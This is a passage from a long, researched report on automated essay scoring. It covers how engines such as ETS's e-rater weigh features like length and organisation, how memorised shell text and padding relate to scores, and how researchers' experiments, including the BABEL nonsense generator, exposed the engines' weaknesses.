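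Patterns miss wording that nobody has anticipated, so the researchers added a statistical model that estimates the probability that each word is shell, taking neighbouring words into account. The model used the word's frequency in general English, its frequency in 100,000 test essays, and the share of essay topics on which it appeared. Words such as "claims" and "conclude" are common in persuasive essays on any topic, but less common elsewhere. The model also used the patterns' output, which helped it label "the speaker asserts that" as shell without including the rest of the sentence.

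The researchers tested the program on 50 new essays that two people had also marked by hand. The program found 67 per cent of the words that the first person had marked as shell, and 56 per cent of the words it picked out were ones that person had marked. The second person scored 80 and 69 per cent on the same measures, so even trained readers disagree about where shell begins and ends.

The first person had marked 11.6 per cent of the words as shell, or roughly 49 words in an average essay of about 426. When Madnani and colleagues ran the program on four sets of American presidential and senatorial debates, it labelled only 4 to 5 per cent of the words as shell, against 14 per cent in the essays. They weren't sure how much of the difference arose because the program missed shell in speech, but they thought the debates did contain less. One likely reason is that many of the essay tasks asked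 candidates to respond to somebody else's argument, which calls for phrases like "The speaker claims that".

Shell, the language that organises an argument, is not in itself a sign of gaming. Abraham Lincoln used it when he told an audience that "there is no charitable way to look at that statement" except to conclude that his opponent was crazy. A program that detects shell can't determine whether the writer composed it on the day or memorised it.

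### Whether shell text raises scores

Shell is likely to raise scores because it makes an essay longer, and human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) investigated this in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, using a shell detector and more than 200,000 GRE essays. Candidates took a position on a general statement in the issue essay and analysed someone else's short argument in the argument essay.

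The researchers checked the detector against the judgments of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring, and found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower than the originals, which the researchers attributed to leniency in the original scoring.

The raters' training may explain why shell had no visible effect. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) had experienced raters review GRE essays that people and the engine had scored differently. According to extracts in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on a tutor's website, the raters recognised shell by its generic statements, by paragraphs that began the same way, and by the loss of cohesion once the memorised sentences ran out.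 They said ETS trained them to be neutral towards it and to look for original ideas in the rest of the essay. They also thought some candidates used shell cleverly to improve the structure of essays that had their own ideas.

A British study of a different test had similar results. In *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores*, Wray and Pegg (2009) analysed 233 old scripts by Chinese candidates for IELTS, an English test that reports results in bands. They separated wording that probably reflected the candidate's own knowledge of English from wording copied from the question and from fluent generic text that would fit most essays. Scripts in higher bands had fewer errors and more text that was fluent and specific to the topic. The amount of copied and generic text was about the same in every band at all but one test centre.

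If generic text were a major cause of high scores, essays in the higher bands should contain more of it. But comparing bands could hide a benefit, because weak writers have more reason to memorise. A memorised introduction may have lifted a candidate from a low band to a middle one, where her essay would be grouped with those of better writers who used as much generic text but needed it less. To measure the benefit directly, researchers would have to add generic text to some copies of the same essays and have different raters score each version.

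Students who pay for coaching tend to believe that it works. Kim (2021), in *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, interviewed four Korean students who had prepared for ETS's TOEFL English test and found that attending a private cram school for it was common. The students had quickly reached their target scores with the schools' templates, but their academic writing had not improved to match. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style* describes the templates as nearly complete essays of 300 to 350 words, to which the student adds 20 or 30 words about the topic. More than 90 per cent of such an essay is therefore memorised, several times the proportion of shell language that Madnani and colleagues' annotator found in ordinary test essays.

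Four interviews can't establish what the students would have scored without coaching, but their experience need not conflict with the null result for the GRE. Raters may be able to ignore 50 words of shell in an essay that also contains an argument, but when almost everything is template they have little else to judge. The TOEFL also used a different scoring system, which included e-rater, and nobody had trained e-rater to ignore shell.

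### The gap between e-rater and human raters for mainland China

The best-known evidence that memorised text might fool a scoring engine comes from an ETS study of whether e-rater was fair. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali published the study in 2012 and summarised it in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014). They compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country, using random samples of about 3,000 issue essays and 3,000 argument essays from the GRE.

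For most countries, the differences between e-rater and human scores on the issue essay were trivial. For mainland China, e-rater's average was 3.74 on the six-point scale and the human average was 3.29, a difference of 0.45 points. Perelman puts this gap at over half a point, but the 0.60 he quotes from the original article (d) is in standard deviations.

The gap between e-rater and human scores was much smaller for candidates from Taiwan, who share a language with those from mainland China, so language alone was unlikely to explain it. Bridgeman and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. Human raters might give a low score to passages that were slightly off topic, while e-rater would give credit for their grammar and structure. The researchers did not identify memorised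 passages in the essays or show that the gap disappeared without them.

The way ETS set up the engine makes the suggestion more plausible. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that ETS adopted a general version of e-rater for the test, because a single version for all topics was easier to maintain and agreed with human raters almost as well. This version left out the engine's two measures of topic-specific vocabulary, so a paragraph that would fit any topic lost no marks for being general.

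Bridgeman and colleagues also pointed out that the gap for mainland China was smaller on the argument essay, where memorised text is presumably harder to fit in. This reasonably supports their hypothesis, but the later review of discrepant essays complicates it. In the extracts that TOEFL Resources published, raters said shell was common in essays from China, "particularly for argument". If shell was the main cause of the gap, the gap should be larger on the argument essay. Both observations could be right if candidates memorised short framing sentences for the argument essay and longer passages for the issue essay, but neither group of researchers showed this.

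An early summary of that review, in Wendler and Bridgeman, covers 4,005 issue essays written in mainland China in 2009 and 2010. Human raters gave them an average of 2.96 and e-rater gave them 3.41, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations, while the averages for 672 essays from Taiwan were almost equal. The mainland candidates wrote longer essays and made more language errors than candidates overall, yet e-rater scored their organisation and vocabulary above average. Expert raters rescored 90 of the mainland issue essays with especially large discrepancies. The researchers also concluded that e-rater was too lenient about errors, overvalued length and sometimes undervalued content.

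Long essays full of errors could account for much of the gap without any memorisation. But a candidate who recites a long introduction and then struggles through two paragraphs of her own would produce the same pattern of more words, a clear structure and many mistakes. National average scores cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether a particular candidate memorised anything.

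Ramineni and Williamson found that human raters and e-rater also disagreed because raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might decide that an essay with no relevant idea cannot score above 3, however well organised it is. An engine that adds up features has no such limit, so good organisation can make up for a missing idea.

### What test makers have done about it

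When ETS first used e-rater on the GRE, it did not count the engine's score towards the result. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, as of 2014 an essay received the human rater's score if e-rater's score was within half a point of it. If the gap was wider, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. A memorised passage that only e-rater scored highly could lead to an extra reading, but it could not directly raise the candidate's score.

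ETS later gave up part of this protection. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for counting the engine's score in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*. According to the description of the GRE that Perelman quoted in 2020, ETS averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree. If "closely" still means within half a point, an inflated machine score can raise an essay's score by up to a quarter of a point. That is a small advantage for one candidate, but it would go systematically to people who had prepared in a certain way.

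ETS also changed the questions to discourage general memorised responses. It gave candidates one of several specific instructions, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions or to say what evidence would help to evaluate it, instead of always asking them to discuss a statement in general. In a 2009 trial described by Wendler and Bridgeman, volunteers who had just taken the real test wrote 17,356 usable essays to the new instructions, and e-rater's scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as they had on the old ones. The trial showed that ETS could score the new tasks, but it could not show that they deterred memorisation, because the volunteers had nothing to gain from a high score and coaching schools had not yet had a chance to adapt.

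Keeping topics secret to discourage memorisation mostly disadvantages candidates who don't attend a coaching school, because the schools can collect live topics anyway. Ordinary candidates did not prepare an essay for every topic when ETS sent them 27, 54 or 108 topics before a real test. Most practised for less than an hour, and the number of topics made almost no difference to how they studied.

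ETS built software to detect text that closely resembles another candidate's essay. It automates what the Brooklyn College readers did by eye, and should work well against a cram school that gives the same paragraphs to hundreds of students. It won't detect an all-purpose introduction that a student wrote and memorised herself, unless she shares it.

PTE Academic is an English test for study and migration that Pearson scores mainly by AI. In July 2025, Pearson announced that from 7 August it would add human experts to work alongside AI and better detect copied or unoriginal responses (Pearson, 2025). It also added two speaking tasks, in which candidates respond to a situation and summarise a group discussion. These tasks may make recitation harder, since a summary has to match a particular discussion, though Pearson presented them as a way to assess communication in realistic settings.

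Pearson gave no figures for how many responses the new process catches or how often it wrongly flags honest work. It also did not explain how the experts and the AI divide the decisions. Those details matter because many candidates mix memorised passages with their own writing. Someone may open with a memorised paragraph and then write a page of her own, so only part of her response is unoriginal.

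## How scoring engines turn an essay into a number, and why length counts

A memorised introduction can earn points from a scoring engine because the engine measures things like the number of words in each part of an essay, and memorised words count the same as original ones. Ellis Page's 1960s program, Project Essay Grade, introduced this basic method, and ETS still used it in the version of e-rater that its researchers described in 2018.

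### Measuring, weighting and adding

Page fitted his program to human scores by multiple regression, a statistical technique that gives a weight to each countable feature of an essay, such as the number of commas. To score a new essay, the program multiplied each measurement by its weight and added up the results:

score = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Regression chooses the weights that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and human scores. It uses no information about why a feature goes with high scores. If students who argue well also tend to write more paragraphs, an engine that can count paragraphs but can't assess an argument will give the paragraphs some of the credit that raters gave the argument. This makes its predictions more accurate for ordinary essays, so the fitting process doesn't correct it.

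In *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*, Klobucar, Deane and colleagues count more than twelve automated scoring systems, all of which predict human scores by combining features of the text. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett objected that developers usually relied on statistics to determine how to combine the features, and that the features often had no well-reasoned connection to good writing. Developers also tended to run a separate regression for each essay topic, so the features that raised a score could differ between topics.

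According to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004), an early version of e-rater, version 1.3, had about 50 features, and a regression picked eight to twelve of them for each topic. The same feature could raise scores on one topic and lower them on another. Some features also turned out to measure essay length indirectly.

### What e-rater V.2 measures

ETS replaced this arrangement with a small set of features that was the same for every topic. Attali and Burstein (2006) describe ten features in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*.

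| Feature | How the engine computes it |
| --- | --- |
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults per word, on a logarithmic scale |
| Organisation | How many of the expected parts of a five-paragraph essay are present |
| Development | Average number of words in each part |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, according to a standard frequency index |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
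| Topic vocabulary (two features) | The score level whose essays use the most similar words, and the similarity to top-scoring essays |

To measure organisation, the engine first divides the essay into parts. ETS trained a program to find these parts using essays in which people had marked the thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas and conclusion. A complete essay has eight parts: a thesis, three main ideas, three supporting ideas and a conclusion. A missing part lowers the organisation score, but a fourth main idea does not raise it. The score also does not depend on whether the supporting ideas are true or convincing.

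The development measure is the average length of an essay's parts. An essay with all eight parts, averaging 40 words each, is 320 words long. A student who pads each part to 60 words raises her development measure by half, even if she only repeats herself.

The error measures also slightly favour longer essays. The engine takes the logarithm of each error rate, and zero has no logarithm, so it adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words. A 200-word essay with no grammatical errors therefore has an adjusted rate of 1 in 200, while a 400-word essay with none has a rate of 1 in 400 and appears more accurate.

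To score vocabulary, the engine looks up how common each word is in general English. It also measures average word length, on the assumption that better writers use longer words. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman objects that this rewards "plethora" over "many", contrary to the advice of nearly every writing manual. But the reward may be small. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) cite a 2014 experiment in which ETS researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the e-rater scores did not change.

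The topic features come closest to measuring content. The engine turns a new essay into a list of words and gives each word a weight, which rises with the word's frequency in the essay and falls with the number of training essays that contain it. It builds a similar list from the training essays at each of the six score levels, then calculates how closely the new essay's list resembles each one. Word order has no effect on the result, so swapping "fares" and "buses" in "fares pay for buses" leaves the topic score unchanged.

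Cahill and colleagues list twelve features for the 2016 version of e-rater, including sentence variety and correct prepositions. Overall grammaticality, coherence, and the use of source material were new that year. The engine still combined its features by linear regression. The coherence feature relied on transition words and chains of related words, so it measured signs of a connected argument without testing whether one claim followed from another.

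### How two features can outweigh an empty argument

E-rater V.2 first converts each feature to a standard scale, on which 0 is the average of the training essays and 1 is one standard deviation better than average. It then takes a weighted average of the features and rescales it so that machine scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's. Attali and Burstein found that organisation and development generally had the largest weights. In their model for seventh-grade essays, organisation had 33 per cent of the total weight and development had 20 per cent. Across all the models, the two topic features together averaged 15 per cent.

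The following example uses only five features, with invented weights and measurements. Nora states her position in the last paragraph of her essay about late buses. Tom has expanded his essay to five paragraphs by restating each reason several times.

| Feature | Weight | Nora | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | 0.30 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Development | 0.25 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Freedom from errors | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
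| Word choice | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Topic vocabulary | 0.10 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the final step is to double the weighted average and add 3.5, Nora gets 3.6 out of 6 and Tom gets 4.7.

Tom's repetitive essay uses fewer of the words found in good essays on the topic, which lowers his weighted average by 0.20, but organisation adds 0.45 and development adds 0.30. To cancel those gains, he would have to score 7.5 standard deviations below Nora on topic vocabulary, which is practically impossible. The table has no line for the quality of the argument, so Nora gets no credit for explaining why the council refused to raise a tax.

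These weights might have been a reasonable result of the regression. If most students who wrote five long paragraphs also had more to say, the weights would have predicted their scores well.

### The SAT essay of 2005

Engines learn from human raters to reward length. The best-known dispute about this habit concerned an essay scored entirely by people. In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its college admission test. Two trained readers each gave the essay a holistic score from 1 to 6, for a combined score of 2 to 12.

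CJR's *Obfuscate Your Way to the Top* (2005) reports that Perelman looked at scored examples and concluded that "regardless of what a student wrote, the longer the essay, the higher the score". When a College Board official disagreed, Perelman put the data into a spreadsheet, then told the New York Times that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

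He also noticed that several of the essays were full of factual errors. *MIT study* (2013), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia entry, adds that the College Board did not claim to grade for accuracy. This policy is defensible, since students can't look anything up during the test and it would be impractical for readers to check every date. But students who don't have to get their examples right can write faster, and so write more.

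Five years later a 14-year-old in New York, Milo Beckman, reached a similar conclusion after his own weaker but longer essay got a better score. According to UPI (2010), he asked fellow students how many lines they had written and what they had scored. He collected 115 replies and calculated that the probability of so strong a relation occurring by chance was 10⁻¹⁸, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. The respondents were not a random sample, and they may have misremembered how many lines they wrote.

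*Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board's answer by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, examined 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. Staff counted the words, and the correlation between word count and total score was 0.62. Length explained 39 per cent of the variance in scores. By their figures, an extra 100 words predicts a score about 1.3 points higher on the 12-point scale.

That is a strong relation, but far weaker than Perelman's remark suggests. When scores were predicted from length, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.36 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the prediction would be within one point of the actual total for a little over half of the essays and off by more than two points for about one in seven. Perelman had used a small set of essays that the College Board provided for training raters. Such essays are usually clear examples of each score, which would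 make the relation look stronger than it is in ordinary essays.

Kobrin and colleagues also found that five-paragraph essays had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for one-paragraph essays. Most of this advantage came from length. After adjusting for word count, the researchers found no significant difference between the scores of five-paragraph and three-paragraph essays. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4, and those that did not averaged 5.3, but adjusting for word count shrank this gap to 0.7 points.

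They defended some reward for length, arguing that a student needs a certain number of words to develop a point of view. They mentioned a 220-word essay that scored 11 out of 12 and a 329-word essay that scored 12. Individual cases like these show that a high score didn't require a long essay, but not how much a typical student could gain by padding.

### How much of the score length explains

Kobrin's result is at the low end for short timed essays. When Attali and Burstein were redesigning e-rater in 2004, they analysed almost 18,000 essays by schoolchildren and by candidates for the TOEFL and the GMAT, a business school admission test. The correlation between word count and the average human score ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, and they called length the most important objectively calculated predictor of human scores. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues,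 2020) reports that in *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein's 2004 study of TOEFL essays, a model using only word count and its square explained 53 per cent of the variance in the human scores.

| Source | Essays | Share of score variance explained by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kobrin and colleagues | SAT, 25 minutes | 39% |
| Attali and Burstein, 2004 | Schools, GMAT and TOEFL | About 50–69% |
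| Chodorow and Burstein | TOEFL | 53% |
| Perelman | 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| Perelman | One hour | About 20% |
| Perelman | 72 hours | 10% or less |

Perelman assembled his figures from College Board reports, Beckman's poll and writing tests he had given at MIT. He thinks length matters so much on the SAT because students have to write in a hurry about something they may never have considered. He cites a 1990 study of psychology coursework that had no time limit and a maximum of 1,250 words. Length explained only 1.7 per cent of the variance in grades in that study.

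Time may not be the whole explanation. Coursework and tests lasting several days often specify a length, and if nearly every paper is between 2,000 and 2,500 words, length can't explain much of the difference in grades. The studies also differed in their students and subjects. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher would have to give similar students the same topic, with no word limit, and change only the time allowed.

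Still, the pattern is a problem for machine scoring, because engines usually score short timed essays. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, argues that engines become less accurate as pieces get longer, which gives test makers a reason to keep writing tasks short.

### Why better writers might write more

There is a good case for giving some credit for length. Deane argued that fluency leaves a writer more attention for her argument. If so, it should also help her write more in half an hour. Cahill and colleagues describe a natural link between writing well under time pressure and writing at length. The link should be especially strong for people writing in a foreign language, because the language itself takes up much of their attention.

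Fleckenstein and colleagues tested this with 2,389 English essays by secondary school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question, and trained ETS raters scored their essays. The researchers estimated each student's general English proficiency from grades, reading and listening tests, and confidence in writing. Proficiency correlated with essay length at only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability together explained 38 per cent of the variance in essay scores, and adding length raised this to 62 per cent.

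The extra 24 per cent that length predicted beyond general proficiency could reflect the raters' bias towards long essays, but it could also reflect writing skill, which a listening test doesn't measure. The researchers acknowledged that their measure of proficiency was incomplete.

They also had 84 trainee teachers score essays of different lengths that had received the same score from the ETS raters. The trainees gave higher scores to the shorter ones, especially among weak essays. Among essays that ETS had scored 2, the short ones averaged 2.33 and the long ones 1.49.

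The result is hard to interpret because the ETS scores may favour length. If they do, a short essay with a 2 is better than a long essay with a 2, and the trainees were right. Fleckenstein and colleagues considered it implausible that beginners were less biased than trained raters, and concluded that the trainees undervalued length. But training does not necessarily remove the bias. Two earlier studies they cite found that length was slightly more closely related to experienced raters' scores than to novices' scores.

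Kobrin and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment, in which researchers would write versions of an essay with the same examples but different lengths and have raters score them as usual. The differences in scores would show how much length alone matters.

### Whether engines mostly count words

Perelman criticizes scoring engines more strongly than he does the SAT. He argues that their scores agree with human scores mainly because both depend on length, and that engines "do not react to language; they merely count it".

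E-rater measures organisation by the number of parts in an essay and development by their average length. Multiplying the two gives the number of words. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found in 2008 that both features were so closely related to total length that they could use a word count instead. An engine can therefore depend heavily on length without having a feature called length.

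Attali and Burstein, researchers at ETS, conceded that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, and wrote that "clearly, such a system is not valid". In the 2004 design, they had made length an explicit feature so that they could control its weight. By 2006 length was no longer one of the ten features, and they said they had taken great care to make the measures relatively independent of it.

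Chodorow and Burstein compared two earlier versions of the engine. The 1999 version predicted human scores little better than length alone. The 2001 version did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and on the variety and complexity of vocabulary. Even after the researchers controlled for length, human raters and the newer version showed the same pattern of differences in average scores between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese.

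This is evidence that engines can measure more than length. The other things they measure may not include the quality of the argument, since a student can use a more varied vocabulary without giving better reasons. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite research on an American national writing assessment in which standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

Another defence is that machine scores are consistent. Attali and Burstein found nearly 2,000 students who had each written two essays on different topics. The correlation between their two e-rater scores was 0.59, about the same as the 0.58 for the average of two human raters. But students who write a lot on one topic probably write a lot on the next, so a word count would be fairly consistent too.

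Comparing machine scores with students' other writing is more informative. Klobucar and colleagues, who included researchers from ETS, did this with first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Combined e-rater scores for two 45-minute essays correlated at 0.39 with the scores that teachers later gave portfolios of the students' coursework. For an essay that students had 48 hours to write, and that one person scored, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.43. The machine scores therefore contained some information about how students wrote when they had more time. Only 116 students had both machine and portfolio scores, and 56 had both portfolio and 48-hour scores, so the small difference between the correlations means little. The researchers did not report how well word count alone correlated with the portfolio scores.

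ETS could reduce the reliance on length by weighting features differently. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) gave every feature equal weight instead of setting the weights by regression. The resulting scores were just as reliable and correlated significantly less with essay length.

### What happens when writers add words on purpose

The studies of length mostly describe people who were trying to write a good essay. The 1.3-point difference associated with 100 extra words on the SAT comes from comparing different students. Those who wrote more may have had more ideas, known more about the topic, or written more fluently. Adding 100 words of repetition gives a student none of these advantages, but an engine fitted to the earlier essays will raise her score as if it did.

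A rough calculation from the SAT figures shows how padding would weaken the relation between length and human scores. Suppose half of the students learn to add 100 words, weak and strong writers are equally likely to do it, and human raters ignore the padding. The correlation would fall from 0.62 to about 0.53, and the share of variance explained would fall from 39 to 28 per cent. Length would still look like a useful predictor in a study of the whole group, but an engine that scored by length would give every padded essay 1.3 unearned points.

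Refitting the engine to the new essays would only partly solve this. It would lower the reward for 100 extra words to about 0.9 points, because some of those words would now be padding. Students who padded would still gain, while students who wrote more because they had more to say would get less credit than before. The ranking would stay the same if everyone added exactly 100 words, but coaching is rarely spread so evenly.

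High agreement with human raters can't rule this out in advance. Bridgeman (2012), of ETS, rejected the claim that a machine will never predict a candidate's score on a future human-scored essay as well as a human rater can. He may well be right about ordinary candidates. But if the future essay is also timed and its human raters also reward length, an engine could predict the score partly by measuring length.

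### Human checks on machine scores

How much a student gains from padding also depends on whether a person reads the essay. In the early 2000s, ETS combined an e-rater score with a human rating for each GMAT essay. Enright and Quinlan, in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, described a similar proposal for one of the two TOEFL writing tasks. If the two ratings are averaged, padding that adds a point to the engine's rating and nothing to the human's raises the final score by half a point. It may add more if the human rater also likes long essays.

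ETS also built in warnings, called advisories, that flag essays whose machine scores may be unreliable, such as those that are off-topic or too repetitive. As of 2018, flagged essays in high-stakes tests typically went to a person for review, according to Cahill and colleagues. An advisory for repetition should catch a student who copies the same paragraph five times but is less likely to catch one who makes the same point in five different ways.

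Classroom software often has no such check. Criterion, the ETS service that Klobucar and colleagues studied, gives students an e-rater score as soon as they submit an essay. The university in New Jersey used low scores only to identify students who might need tutoring. Of the 93 students it identified, 12 ended the course with a D or an F. The others may have benefited from help, or the engine may have underestimated them, but a misleading score did little damage in either case. The greater risk in a classroom is that students can revise and resubmit an essay, and so learn which changes raise the score.

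## Nonsense essays that scored well, and the filters built to catch them

While ETS was considering e-rater for the GRE, it arranged an early test with essays written to exploit the engine.

### Experts try to trick e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues described a study in which ETS invited people with expertise in writing or language to trick its scoring engine, e-rater, into giving the wrong score. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, the 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. ETS told them how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. The researchers asked each person to answer two GRE questions twice, aiming once for a higher score than the essay deserved and once for a lower one, and to explain why each attempt should work. The participants wrote 63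 essays, an average of 2.3 each instead of the four requested.

Two trained readers scored every essay on the usual six-point scale. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any writer was trying to do. Their scores were within one point of each other for 92 per cent of the essays and correlated at 0.82. E-rater's score was within one point of a reader's for only 65 per cent of the essays and correlated with the two readers' scores at 0.42 and 0.37. In another ETS study from the same period, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote essays in the ordinary way, and e-rater was within one point of the human readers 93 per cent of the time.

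The writers found it much easier to push a score up than down. Of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to overrate, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from the readers. Twenty of those gaps were at least one point, and eight were at least two. Of the 24 essays they expected it to underrate, only ten got a lower score, and never by more than two points. The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays.

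The 26 successes out of 30 probably overstate how good the tricks were. Six of the gaps were only half a point, the smallest possible between a whole-number score and the average of two others, and honest essays often show gaps that small. E-rater at the time also gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did, so a deliberately bad essay would tend to score too high without any trick. The same tendency should have helped writers who wanted a good essay to score badly, but they first had to write a very good essay, which is harder.

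The largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the human readers' scores came from repetition. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others copied a single paragraph repeatedly, changing a few key words and the order of the sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement, says some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. A copied paragraph has the same vocabulary and sentence structure as the original and makes the essay longer, so an engine that doesn't compare paragraphs will give credit for it again.

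Copying takes no skill, so a candidate could easily do it if the test software allowed it. It is also easy to detect, and ETS added a check for it. The experts' less extreme methods are harder to deal with. Some experts rambled or argued illogically while using complex sentences and many words from the topic, and e-rater overrated those essays too. Many honest candidates write like that when they run out of ideas.

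NCTE adds that the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. In a better-known example from Perelman, Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of machine scoring, ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early engines, which gave the 271-word speech only 2s and 3s. The speech was not an answer to an essay question, so the low scores may be weaker evidence against the engines than they seem.

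### How an advisory sends an essay to a human reader

Powers and colleagues warned in their abstract that e-rater might evaluate essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS responded partly by changing the engine and partly by adding advisories, each of which flags one kind of oddity. According to Perelman, e-rater has advisories for essays that repeat words, phrases or sentences too often, stray off topic, restate the question, are too short or too long, or have a structure the engine can't analyse.

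An advisory doesn't lower an essay's score. In a high-stakes exam, ETS typically sends an essay with an advisory to a person. An online practice test usually has no person available, and Cahill and colleagues suggest reporting a score of 0 in that case.

ETS tested some of these checks on GRE essays written in 2006 and 2007. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the advisories for repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and too many problems together filtered out 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that human raters had scored 0. Those are good results for essays that people considered unscorable, but they do not show whether the checks would catch an essay written to score well. ETS did not yet use the engine on the test, so very few of the candidates who got a 0 can have been trying to exploit it.

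On the GRE, a wide gap between the human and machine scores can bring in another reader even without an advisory. This safeguard can catch tricks that ETS did not anticipate, but it requires a person to read every essay it covers.

### Swapping ordinary words for rarer ones

Once ETS could flag repeated paragraphs, students who wanted to cheat had reason to try something less obvious. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested a trick that a student could plausibly learn, which was to memorise a list of long, rare synonyms and substitute them for ordinary words during the test. They simulated this with a program that chose the words at random. Replacing up to 5 per cent of the words left 80 to 90 per cent of the e-rater scores unchanged.

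Perelman objects that 5 per cent is very little, only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The way e-rater measures vocabulary makes his objection stronger. Cahill and colleagues list the measure as NWF_MEDIAN, which suggests that the engine uses the median word frequency. If the engine in the experiment did the same, making one word in twenty rarer would hardly change the median, however rare the new words were. A student who used rare words throughout her essay could change it a lot.

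The experiment is still useful evidence about ordinary candidates. A student who learns 20 impressive words and puts them into a 400-word essay is doing roughly what Bejar and colleagues simulated, and this usually doesn't raise her score. She might do a little better than the program because she can choose words that fit, but she would also have to remember the list while writing the rest of the essay.

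Other engines may be easier to exploit. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman altered real short-answer responses by making them longer, reusing words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary. They tried the altered answers on the three open-source systems that had done best in a short-answer scoring competition. Some of these simple changes had a substantial effect, but this varied greatly between systems. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could estimate an engine's vulnerability from its design alone.

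### A program that writes nonsense

Defenders of machine scoring typically answered experiments like the one in 2001 by saying that experts could trick an engine but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman says he decided to test this claim with another computer, something less intelligent than any student.

In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Beckman had earlier polled his schoolmates about the length of their SAT essays. The team based the program largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

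BABEL generates an essay from one to three keywords typed in by the user. Cahill and colleagues say that it is based on the Dada Engine, software that produces random text from a grammar, or set of rules for combining words and phrases. One sentence frame in the published examples places the topic in two academic fields, so that snow "lies in the realm of literature" along with philosophy, and vocation lies in the study of reality and the area of semantics. Another frame is a question about why one thing has some quality to such a degree for another, followed by an answer. BABEL fills the gaps in these frames with the keywords, related words, and rare adjectives and nouns. Engadget (2014) reprinted a typical result from an essay on privacy: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent."

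Several frames imitate what teachers ask for. Some begin with transitions such as "Additionally", and others mention what the writer has learned in philosophy class, which looks like a supporting example. The grammar is mostly sound, but one excerpt Perelman quotes, from an essay that still got a 6, contains "a affirmation" and the invented word "enlightenmented". Studies he cites found that ETS's Criterion software identified only about 40 per cent of article errors.

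BABEL essays also got high scores from three other engines: LightSide; EASE, which MIT had developed for edX; and My Access, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric. The team could not try Pearson's engine. A New York Times reporter had asked Pearson to give Perelman access in 2012, but an executive refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Perelman says that ETS would let him use e-rater directly only if the company could review anything he published about e-rater and make him remove references to ETS. He instead used ScoreItNow, a practice site where anyone could pay to write GRE essays and have e-rater score them.

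### What the practice site gave BABEL

BABEL normally produced about 500 words because some engines accepted no more than that, but ScoreItNow accepted up to 1,000. To use the extra room, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. He had 38 essays scored, half on issue questions and half on argument questions. Sixteen got a 6, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4.

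Length mattered a lot to the scores across Perelman's full list of essays. Fourteen of the sixteen top-scoring essays were between 950 and 999 words long.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
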